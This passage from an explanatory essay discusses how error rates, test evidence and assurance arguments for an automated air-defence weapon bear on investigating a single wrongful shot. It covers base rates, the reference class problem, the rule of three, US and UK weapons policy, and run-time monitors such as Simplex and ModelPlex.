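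Finding a discrepancy does not establish what caused the harm. Suppose the gun's codes were a day old, but the helicopter's transponder was also broken and its pilot had strayed from the corridor. The claim did not cover the shot, because the gun's configuration differed from the one the claim assumed. But the old codes made no difference, because the helicopter would not have replied whatever codes the gun held.

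### When most tracks are friendly

The limit p applies to tracks that are in fact non-hostile, but an operator doesn't know which tracks those are. The operator sees that the system has flagged a track as hostile and needs to know how likely the flag is to be right, which depends on the traffic as well as on the system.

Take a system that flags 99 per cent of hostile tracks and 1 in 1,000 non-hostile ones. If r non-hostile tracks appear for each hostile one, then:

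P(hostile | flagged) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.001 × r)

| Non-hostile tracks per hostile track | Correct flags per hostile track | Wrong flags per hostile track | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.001 | About 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.1 | About 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1 | About 50% |
| 4,000 | 0.99 | 4 | About 20% |

The system's error rates are the same in every row. At 4,000 to 1, roughly the ratio of friendly to hostile traffic in the Iraq war of 2003, about four flags in five are wrong even though the system is working as its makers claimed. A change in this ratio would not break any of the gun's 11 conditions either. p depends on what kinds of non-hostile track arrive, not on how many hostile ones do.

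An operator who trusts a flag because "the system is wrong only once in 1,000" has therefore confused two probabilities, though few people would notice the mistake in the seconds available. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first system's, requiring both to agree would raise the 20 per cent to about 99.6 per cent but lower detection from 99 to 98 per cent. A second check that relied on the same radar picture would help much less.

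### One shot, many classes

Even the 20 per cent figure is an average over all flagged tracks. A flagged track on a published airline route is less likely to be hostile than one that has just left an enemy airfield. Every event belongs to many classes with different rates, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main alternatives to defining probability as a frequency, including probability as degree of belief, either face their own version of the problem or give little guidance on what to do. Part of his answer is to treat every probability as conditional, so that nobody has to look for the one true probability of an event. He concedes that this leaves open the practical question of which conditional probability should guide a decision.

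Suppose the navy compiles records of 10,000 non-hostile tracks that met all the gun's conditions. These numbers are invented.

| Class | Tracks | Wrong engagements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-hostile tracks | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Birds | 6,000 | 1 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Hobby drones | 3,900 | 4 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Survey drones | 100 | 5 | 1 in 20 |
| Survey drones flying straight at the ship | 4 | 2 | 1 in 2 |

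The gun's maker can truthfully quote 1 in 1,000, and the owner of a survey drone that the gun shot down can truthfully quote 1 in 20, or 1 in 2 if the drone was heading for the ship. The narrower class uses more of what is known about the event, which is a reason to prefer it, but four tracks are far too few to establish a rate. The original trials might not have revealed the problem either. If 30 of the 3,000 used survey drones, there was a 21 per cent chance that the gun would classify all 30 correctly despite an error rate of 1 in 20. To claim 1 in 1,000 for survey drones alone, at the same confidence, the testers would need about 3,000 error-free trials with them.

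It makes sense to choose the classes before anything goes wrong, because afterwards each party has a reason to prefer a different class. The gun's assurance case could set a separate limit for each type of object, with a much stricter one for helicopters than for gulls, but this would mean paying for extra trials.

Doctors face the same difficulty when they apply study results to one patient. One proposal is to treat the patient's probability as a credence, or personal degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objects that the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should shape that belief. More data helps. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for one individual. A navy with records from its whole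 fleet could discover that the gun performs badly on survey drones and fix it, but still could not calculate the one correct risk for a particular drone.

### How courts move from groups to individuals

Courts constantly have to apply general findings to individual cases. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, distinguish framework evidence from diagnostic evidence. Framework evidence describes a general finding, such as the finding that benzene can cause leukaemia. Diagnostic evidence applies that finding to the case at hand, for example to determine whether benzene caused this plaintiff's leukaemia. They argue that a court should admit diagnostic evidence only if the framework behind it is sound, and that a sound framework is not enough by itself.

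Eyewitness testimony is their clearest example. Psychologists have good evidence that identifications are less reliable when, for example, a weapon was present or the witness and suspect are of different races. Yet almost all researchers agree that they cannot tell a jury whether a particular witness was mistaken, or even give a percentage chance. Courts have reacted inconsistently. In *United States v Smith* (2009), the court let an expert explain the research but not discuss the witnesses in the case. In *State v McLean* (2007), a North Carolina appeals court upheld a decision to exclude an expert who had not interviewed the witnesses or visited the scene.

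By this division, an assurance case is framework evidence, and a finding about one shot also needs diagnostic evidence. Investigators of shootdowns have an advantage over eyewitness researchers because they can usually identify the target from wreckage or flight records. Establishing why the system fired is harder. Faigman and colleagues point out that diagnostic experts need some way to learn whether they were right. Fingerprint examiners can take proficiency tests, but a mechanic who blames a car fire on an oil leak may be unable to check that diagnosis if the fire destroyed the car. Similarly, an investigator without the gun's recorded radar data may be unable to check an explanation of why it fired.

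The law on toxic exposure makes a similar distinction about causes. A plaintiff must prove general causation, that the exposure can cause such an injury, and specific causation, that it did so in this case. *Differential Etiology*, a law review article, describes how experts often have only group-level studies for the first question but must then testify about the second. Suppose a gun wrongly engages 1 in 1,000 non-hostile tracks with current codes and 5 in 1,000 with old ones. If old codes only ever add errors, about four in five of the wrong engagements with old codes would not have happened with current ones. So 80 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that old codes caused the wrong engagement of a particular helicopter, but records from that case can quickly change it. If another ship with current codes got a correct IFF reply from the same helicopter a minute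 earlier, the transponder was working, and the old codes become a much stronger explanation.

### Confidence in the argument

A limit of 1 in 1,000 describes how often the gun fails, which is separate from how far to trust the argument for that limit. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this trust to confidence in a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, people can have 95 per cent confidence in them. That figure describes the forecaster's record, and it would be separate from the forecast even if the forecast were itself a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of sun.

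The gun's trials also came with a 95 per cent confidence figure, but it accounts only for chance variation in 3,000 trials. It is valid only if the trials were independent, the log was accurate and the trial tracks resembled real traffic. Confidence in the argument has to reflect doubts about those assumptions too.

Rushby combines the two quantities by considering separately what happens if the argument is sound and what happens if it isn't. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, express the same idea as a formula for overall risk:

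R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

P(ok) is the probability that the argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is, and R(not ok) is the risk if it isn't. Suppose reviewers are 95 per cent confident in the safety argument for the gun, and that the gun errs on one in 1,000 non-hostile tracks if the argument is correct and one in 20 if it isn't. The overall risk is then about 3.5 in 1,000, most of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Halving the error rate that applies if the argument is correct would lower the total only to about 3 in 1,000, while raising confidence in the argument to 99 per cent would lower it to about 1.5 in 1,000.

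The same invented numbers help distinguish a residual failure from a claim that never had adequate support. If the gun wrongly engages its first non-hostile track, confidence in the argument should fall from 95 per cent to about 28 per cent, because that error is 50 times more likely if the argument is wrong than if it is right. If the gun makes the same error after handling 100 non-hostile tracks correctly, confidence should still be about 98 per cent. The same error can therefore support different findings, depending on the gun's service history. The calculation considers only two possible error rates, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

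### Attempts to calculate confidence

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to calculate figures like the 95 per cent from the parts of the argument. The easiest method is to multiply the probabilities of the individual claims. Rushby calculates that ten independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, give about 0.90 for the top claim, and that 100 of them give only 0.37. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and does not need the claims to be independent. With 100 claims at 1 per cent doubt each, the doubts total 100 per cent, so the guaranteed minimum confidence in the top claim is zero.

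Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on part of a safety case for an advanced AI model. That part concerned whether the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. It had seven components that needed a probability, and each needed about 99.3 per cent for the overall figure to reach 95 per cent. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about uncertain future events, and the full case would need even higher ones. Under both methods, each additional claim that is in any doubt also lowers the total, so a more thorough case scores worse. Barrett and colleagues still found the exercise useful, because estimating the numbers can expose weaknesses in a case.

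More elaborate methods also have problems. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a NASA report that became a journal article in 2017. Five used Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities), six tracked uncertainty separately from belief, and one used weighted averages. For nine of the methods, Graydon and Holloway found examples that gave implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

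One of their examples involved a system with 21 hazards. When they changed the evidence about a single hazard from mostly favourable to strongly unfavourable, the score for the sufficiency of the whole case fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they then listed 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or its evidence, the score fell to 0.08. With another technique, they cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 per cent to 86. For a gun, that would mean being 86 per cent confident that it was safe while being almost certain that its makers had missed some hazards.

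Only two of the 12 techniques had any empirical support, which consisted of an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on such calculations to decide whether to field a critical system until much stronger evidence exists. They suggested testing whether different people get similar results, whether harmless changes to an argument's layout affect the results, and whether low confidence predicts accidents.

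Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) check the logic and look for defeaters before they calculate anything, so a case with a hazard list that almost nobody believes would fail before it received a score. Their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) had already made probability only one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, the search for defeaters and the remaining risks. The new method also takes account of how claims work together. If testing and code analysis address the same worry in different ways, having both can raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend simple multiplication or adding up doubts for general use, the methods Barrett and colleagues tried. Those methods may explain some of the difficulty in that study, but the new one still needs somebody to supply a credible number for each piece of evidence.

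The reply deals with the counterexamples through reasoning and worked calculations, not the kind of testing that Graydon and Holloway wanted. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) also found scepticism among practitioners that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

Describing a probability in words can also cause misunderstanding. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also mention the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, before which managers relied on unjustifiably precise risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about the cold. A rough number given with its reasons is probably more useful than a vague phrase or an overly precise number.

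The new method multiplies confidence in a claim by confidence in its side claim, which states what must be true for the reasoning to apply. Reviewers might be 98 per cent confident in the side claim that the gun on the ship is equivalent to the gun in the trials. That is a reasonable way to allow for future days they know nothing about. But an investigator with a complete record of the gun's state on the day of the shot can replace the 98 per cent with a yes or a no. If the answer is no, the 1 in 1,000 figure does not apply to that shot, however confident the reviewers were when they approved the gun.

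## Evidence from tests and the approval to field a system

An error rate such as the fictional gun's 1 in 1,000 comes from trials that end before the system enters service. An authority then judges whether those trials are good enough, under rules that differ between countries. Both the trials and the rules affect what an investigator can later conclude about one shot.

### Live firings, simulators and user tests

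In a live trial, a crew fires real weapons at real targets, usually drones or surrogate missiles over an empty range. It tests the whole system at once, including effects nobody thought to model, but each trial uses up a target and often several missiles.

Hardware-in-the-loop simulation feeds artificial radar returns to the system's real computers, which run the same code as in combat. Testers can present thousands of simulated aircraft without flying any, but the results depend on how accurately the simulator imitates echoes, clutter and transponders. Some tests combine real targets with simulation. In one, a Patriot battery tracked a real low-flying object that stood in for a cruise missile, then engaged it only in simulation.

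Developmental tests check whether the equipment meets its specification. In operational tests, ordinary troops use it in conditions that resemble combat. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational tests and publishes a yearly report on major weapons.

DOT&E's *Patriot* covers the American budget year 2013, when missiles from the Patriot family destroyed seven targets in five flight tests.

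| Date | Targets destroyed | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | One ballistic, one cruise | The radar developed a fault, which the crew cleared in time |
| November 2012 | One cruise | The radar, launcher and command post belonged to MEADS, a planned replacement for Patriot |
| December 2012 | One ballistic | The second missile destroyed itself, as intended, after the first one hit |
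| April 2013 | One ballistic | One missile failed to launch, and another guided itself less accurately than its specification requires |
| June 2013 | One ballistic, one cruise | The battery engaged both almost simultaneously |

Every target in the table represented a threat. The report gives no number of friendly aircraft for any test, and its recommendations suggest that the programme still lacked tests in crowded airspace. DOT&E urged the Army to test Patriot in exercises with "large numbers of different aircraft types", and to launch targets unannounced within long time windows. DOT&E had made both recommendations before, and was repeating them a decade after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq.

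Soldiers also tested a new software version, Post Deployment Build 7, between May 2012 and January 2013. The Army had moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy, so skill varied widely among those who remained. DOT&E judged the training inadequate for complex engagements, as it had in tests of two earlier versions. It wanted future test units to have the same mix of skill as the Army at large, which would make the results a better guide to how ordinary crews perform.

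### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the gun has the same unknown probability p of misclassifying each non-hostile track, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without an error is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

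| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Supporting a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. A single failure during testing raises the number further, to about 4,700 for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. If the gun's true rate were worse than 1 in 1,000, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 trials. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the trials.

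Patriot intercepted all seven of its targets. At the same confidence, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 35 per cent, or 39 per cent if the test that used another system's radar is left out. These figures rest on the generous assumption that very different targets are repetitions of one trial, and they cover only missed threats. The public results include no trials on friendly aircraft, so they set no upper limit on the rate of wrong engagements, though classified reports may contain more.

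At seven targets a year, 3,000 live interceptions would take more than 400 years. Testing for wrong engagements is much easier because it requires no live firing. Friendly aircraft can fly past the radar with the launcher off while the software classifies them, and a large exercise might produce hundreds of tracks in a week.

The tracks collected in such exercises may not be independent. Suppose a navy collects 3,000 friendly tracks over ten days, and all the aircraft use the same IFF codes on any given day. A fault that depends on the day's codes would affect either every track that day or none. For that fault, the navy has carried out only ten trials, and ten clean days rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a fault that occurs on more than about 26 per cent of days. The testers therefore have to work out which causes of error the tracks share before they can decide what counts as one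 trial.

### How low a rate testing can support

In a 1993 article on life-critical software, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined how much testing it takes to support very strong reliability claims. Civil aviation often uses a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for life-critical functions. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers in parallel would still need about 340 years.

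Air defence can require similarly low error rates. If 1,000 friendly aircraft cross a battery's area every day, a limit of one wrong engagement in ten years means about 1 in 3.7 million tracks. Showing that by testing alone would take roughly 11 million independent trials without an error.

Butler and Finelli rejected two ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs, but they found that this also takes too much testing when the target failure rate is so low. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and confirming this at such low rates would take an infeasible number of tests.

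There was already evidence that separately written programs do not fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students separately wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six made no errors, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were hard to handle correctly, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

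The experiment also shows that a million trials can be practical when the test is run entirely in simulation. A modern test centre can simulate thirty thousand tracks without much difficulty. Realism is harder to achieve, because the rule of three applies to the simulated traffic, and its result holds for real traffic only to the extent that the two are alike.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record predicts. Someone who has almost no opinion about a system beforehand and sees it run without failure for some period should give it only about an even chance of doing so for the same period again. On that basis, after 3,000 clean trials, the gun would have about a 50 per cent chance of handling its next 3,000 non-hostile tracks without an error. A more confident prediction requires a strong belief in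 the system before testing starts, and they doubted that anyone could justify a belief strong enough for the most demanding reliability targets.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing starts, for instance that the developers were careful and used a proven design. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible error rate, and few people hold opinions that detailed. In 2011 Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues proposed a more cautious method, which became known as conservative Bayesian inference. Reviewers state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method fills in the rest in the way that is worst for the claim.

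Suppose reviewers are 90 per cent confident, based on how the gun was built, that it errs on at most 1 in 10,000 non-hostile tracks, and have no view about the other 10 per cent. If the claim is that it errs on at most 1 in 1,000, the worst case puts that 10 per cent just above 1 in 1,000, where the gun would not meet the claim but would be as likely as possible to pass the trials. Even then, about 830 trials without an error are enough for 95 per cent confidence in the claim, and 3,000 raise it above 99 per cent.

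With an initial confidence of only 50 per cent, the reviewers would need about 3,270 clean trials, slightly more than the 3,000 in the gun's case, so the method does not always reduce the amount of testing. There are also claims that testing cannot support in the worst case. If the reviewers start 90 per cent confident in 1 in 10,000 and want to be 95 per cent confident in that same figure, no number of clean trials will be enough. The remaining 10 per cent could lie on failure rates so close to the limit that they would be hard to distinguish by testing from rates within it.

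The result depends on the initial 90 per cent, which comes from judgement about development. This helps a later investigator because the judgement is stated as a single belief that somebody can challenge, and the inference uses no assumptions beyond those the reviewers were willing to state.

### When trials stop resembling use

A test result carries over to service only if the mix of traffic is similar. Suppose the gun misclassifies 1 in 5,000 drones and 1 in 200 helicopters. In trials where 99 per cent of the tracks are drones, its overall error rate is about 1 in 4,000, and it has a 48 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If helicopters make up 30 per cent of the tracks on a later patrol, the error rate rises to about 1 in 600. Unlike a change in the balance of hostile and friendly tracks, this change in traffic raises the error rate.

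Testers can partly protect themselves by oversampling difficult objects and then weighting the results by how common each object is. This works for kinds of traffic they can name, but it helps less against an opponent who changes tactics in response to the system, because recordings made before deployment don't contain that behaviour.

A software update can also make earlier test results misleading. DOT&E reported that Patriot's Build 7 performed better than the previous version against some threats and worse against others. The old results would have overstated Build 7's performance against the second group. The Army also had not thoroughly examined its updated operating procedures before the test, and the procedures crews used against some threats reduced the system's performance.

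To keep using the old evidence, the gun's makers could replay the recorded radar data from all 3,000 trials through version 4.3. If the new version gives the right answer every time, the old trials may count for it too. But if they used those recordings to tune version 4.3, the replay shows only that it handles tracks it was tuned on, and they need new ones. Another 300 trials without a failure would, on their own, support only a claim that the system fails at most 1 time in 100.

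### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. An air defence system in automatic mode therefore counts as autonomous. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover software that isolates computers.

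The directive requires "rigorous" verification of hardware and software and "realistic" developmental and operational tests. These must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt. The directive contains no error rate, number of trials or confidence level, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It defines reducing failures as lowering unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, and explicitly not as never firing.

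For traceability, the directive requires the technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This would help someone understand how the classifier works. The directive does not set out a record of each engagement, which an investigator of one shot would need.

After initial operational testing, developers must test any further change to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. The directive also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct bad behaviour. These requirements are in tension, because every quick correction produces a version that has been tested less.

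Three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", just as the gun's tenth condition gives none for "resembles".

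Many defensive systems don't go through that review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that select only materiel targets and defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks. Ships' close-in guns fit that description well. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, but they skip the senior review, which includes a check that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

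Commanders must use these weapons consistently with their "design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine" and approval. This requirement may be the most useful one for checking a single decision, because it obliges commanders to stay within the limits of the test evidence each time they use a weapon, and an investigator can compare the crew's actions with those limits.

### British policy and Article 36

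The British counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which the Ministry of Defence calls its principal framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022. One of them, reliability, requires an AI system to perform within acceptable limits, which its owners must review and test regularly, especially if the system learns or moves to a new context. Another requires the relevant people to understand AI systems and their outputs. JSP 936 concerns AI, so a gun that follows fixed rules may fall outside it and depend on ordinary weapons safety rules.

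Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) also draws on civilian methods. Its notice on machine learning in military aircraft lists AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learned components, among the guidance that applicants can consider.

General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Joint Forces Command, told a House of Lords hearing that an autonomous weapon would need measures including simulation during design, extensive trials, user training, monitoring in service and regular reviews (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He also thought it possible to codify what a weapon can and cannot do clearly enough for a commander to use it with a very low, though not zero, chance of error. The commander would also have to be able to decide against using the weapon if circumstances had changed.

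Britain and the United States both review the legality of new weapons. Britain's duty comes from Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of new and modified weapons.

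| Instrument | Testing | Traceability | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Rigorous and realistic, with no numerical pass mark | Staff can audit and explain the technology and data sources | New tests, and new senior approval for substantial changes to weapons that need it |
| British AI principles, applied through JSP 936 | Reliable performance within acceptable limits | Relevant people understand the system and its outputs | Regular review and testing, especially in new contexts |
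| Article 36 | No method specified | None specified | Not mentioned, though Red Cross guidance advises reviewing modified weapons |

Legal reviewers consider the weapon's expected use, so they depend on the same trials as the safety assessors. If nobody has measured how often the gun fires at helicopters, a lawyer cannot easily judge whether it can tell military from civilian aircraft. Even after a favourable review, each attack must still comply with the law. Tsvetelina Van Benthem, an international lawyer who appeared alongside Deverell, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that these legal obligations stay the same however fast events move, but what they require depends on the circumstances. A crew could therefore carry out an unlawful attack with a lawful weapon, and the review file alone would not reveal it.

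### Faster approvals and a smaller test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. A smaller office can still set good standards, but it has fewer people to observe tests and question results. *Weapon Systems Testing* (Oakley, 2026) argues that the Pentagon needs to update its testing policies to support its modernisation plans.

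In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered in June 2026 that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days and then reviewed every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* appeared in July. The deadline fell in early September, but no revision seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide. Once yearly revisions begin, an investigator will also have to find out which edition applied when officials approved a weapon.

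The Pentagon has ordered faster approvals for counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Hegseth had told reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), the military services may no longer repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. They must also reuse relevant test data, and lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.

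Reusing evidence for an identical system in an identical use is good practice, and the rule covers the two things that matter most, configuration and use. But it works only if somebody notices when either has changed. A laser moved from an empty stretch of border to the approach of a busy airport has the same configuration, but the traffic around it is very different. If officials describe both uses as "site defence", they may never ask whether the old trials still apply.

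The policy also produces uneven records. Anyone who denies a request must document the reasons and send them to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, but the memorandum's published outline mentions no such duty for approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that the November version directs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". That version also dropped a line about a deputy general counsel helping to coordinate a fielding review. The memorandum does not permit anyone to compromise safety, but an official under a deadline now has a stronger reason to accept borderline evidence than to ask for more trials.

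International law is unlikely to supply a common test standard soon. Before a UN review conference on conventional weapons in November 2026, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the conference ended with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia rejected the word "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributed the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The agreed phrase leaves the instrument's content and legal status open, so it gives reviewers no new test to apply.

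### The trial log after a shooting

Suppose the gun has shot down a friendly helicopter, and an investigator finds no helicopters in the trial log. The investigator then knows, without any records from the ship, that the top claim had no direct evidence for helicopters, although it covered every non-hostile track. That supports the finding that the claim never had adequate support, whatever the crew did that day.

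If the log contains 600 helicopters and no errors, the evidence for helicopters is better but still modest. Taken alone, those trials support an upper limit of about 1 in 200 on the error rate. A log without errors is compatible with the shot being a residual failure and with the gun having held the wrong codes.

The test centre can still help tell these explanations apart. If the ship stored its radar data and settings, engineers can load them into the hardware-in-the-loop rig and run the encounter again. If version 4.2 labels the helicopter hostile with yesterday's codes but not with today's, they have good evidence that the codes made the difference. If it labels the helicopter hostile with both sets, the investigator has to look for another cause, perhaps in the helicopter's transponder or the classifier.

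## Evidence collected while the system operates

A test centre can replay a shot afterwards to find which conditions mattered. Engineers can also build a system that checks some of those conditions as it runs and changes its behaviour when one fails. Such checks work well for physical quantities like height, speed or water level, but it is much harder to check a decision about whether an aircraft is friendly.

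### Run-time assurance

In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce run-time assurance, in which a trusted mechanism overrides unsafe commands from a controller that nobody can fully verify.

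The classic design is the Simplex architecture. An unverified primary controller runs the system during normal operation. If the system nears the edge of its safe region, a runtime monitor switches control to a simpler, verified fallback controller. The primary controller can be a neural network or, as in the F-16, a person. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the earlier design's limits.

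This arrangement makes the assurance case easier to maintain because engineers can update the primary controller without repeating the proof of any safety claim that rests only on the monitor and the fallback. The gun's makers would like to do the same with version 4.3, but can do so only for claims that a monitor can enforce.

The monitor has to act before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. With distance d to the wall and maximum braking a, the highest safe speed is:

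v = √(2ad)

The same formula applies to a gun barrel swinging towards a sector where it must not point. A barrel that turns at 60 degrees per second and brakes at 120 degrees per second squared needs 15 degrees to stop, so the monitor must start braking it at least that far from the edge.

Simplex protects only against faults in the primary controller (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, 2017), so its guarantee depends on the monitor and the fallback both working correctly. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxed part of this requirement by proving that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one of the paper's case studies, the architecture prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

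### ModelPlex step by step

Someone still has to work out what the monitor should check, and an obvious condition can be the wrong one. For example, a monitor that checks whether a water tank has overflowed will raise the alarm only after the water has spilled. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead derives the condition from a safety proof. Its main example is a tank that holds at most m litres and now contains x litres. A controller sets the flow f in litres per second, with negative values for draining, and runs again within ε seconds.

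1. **Write a model.** The controller may choose any flow that satisfies −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, and the water level then changes at rate f.
2. **Prove the model safe before operation.** If the level starts between 0 and m, every possible run of the model keeps it there. The upper limit holds because the water can rise by at most m − x before the controller runs again.
3. **Derive the monitor.** A theorem prover starts from the question of whether the model could have moved from the previous reading to the current one. It simplifies the question until only arithmetic remains.
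4. **Check each step.** While the real tank operates, a computer puts successive readings into the arithmetic.

With a plus sign marking the newer reading and t⁺ for the time since the controller last ran, the derived condition is:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. The examples below use invented numbers. A 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and its controller runs every 2 seconds, so the highest permitted flow is 0.5 litres per second.

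| Monitor | When it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before a command reaches the valve | It rejects a flow of 0.8 because the limit is 0.5 |
| Model monitor | After each step | It flags a level of 9.9 litres after 2 seconds at 0.4, because the model predicts 9.8 |
| Prediction monitor | Before a command takes effect, allowing for disturbances of limited size | It rejects a flow of 0.45 if a leaking valve could add 0.1, because the level could reach 10.1 |

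In the second example, the tank is still safe, but the monitor has detected extra water from a source the model doesn't include, so the proof no longer covers what happens next. If a monitor rejects a command or finds a mismatch, a fallback from the verified model takes over. An exact model would trigger the fallback at every tiny measurement error, so a practical model has to include the expected errors.

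### What a passed check transfers

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a state the proof covers and the model monitor passes at every step, the model allows the observed run. The level at the latest reading is then within its limits. If the controller check also passes, the proof covers the command just issued. Neither check guarantees that the valve will behave as modelled during the next two seconds.

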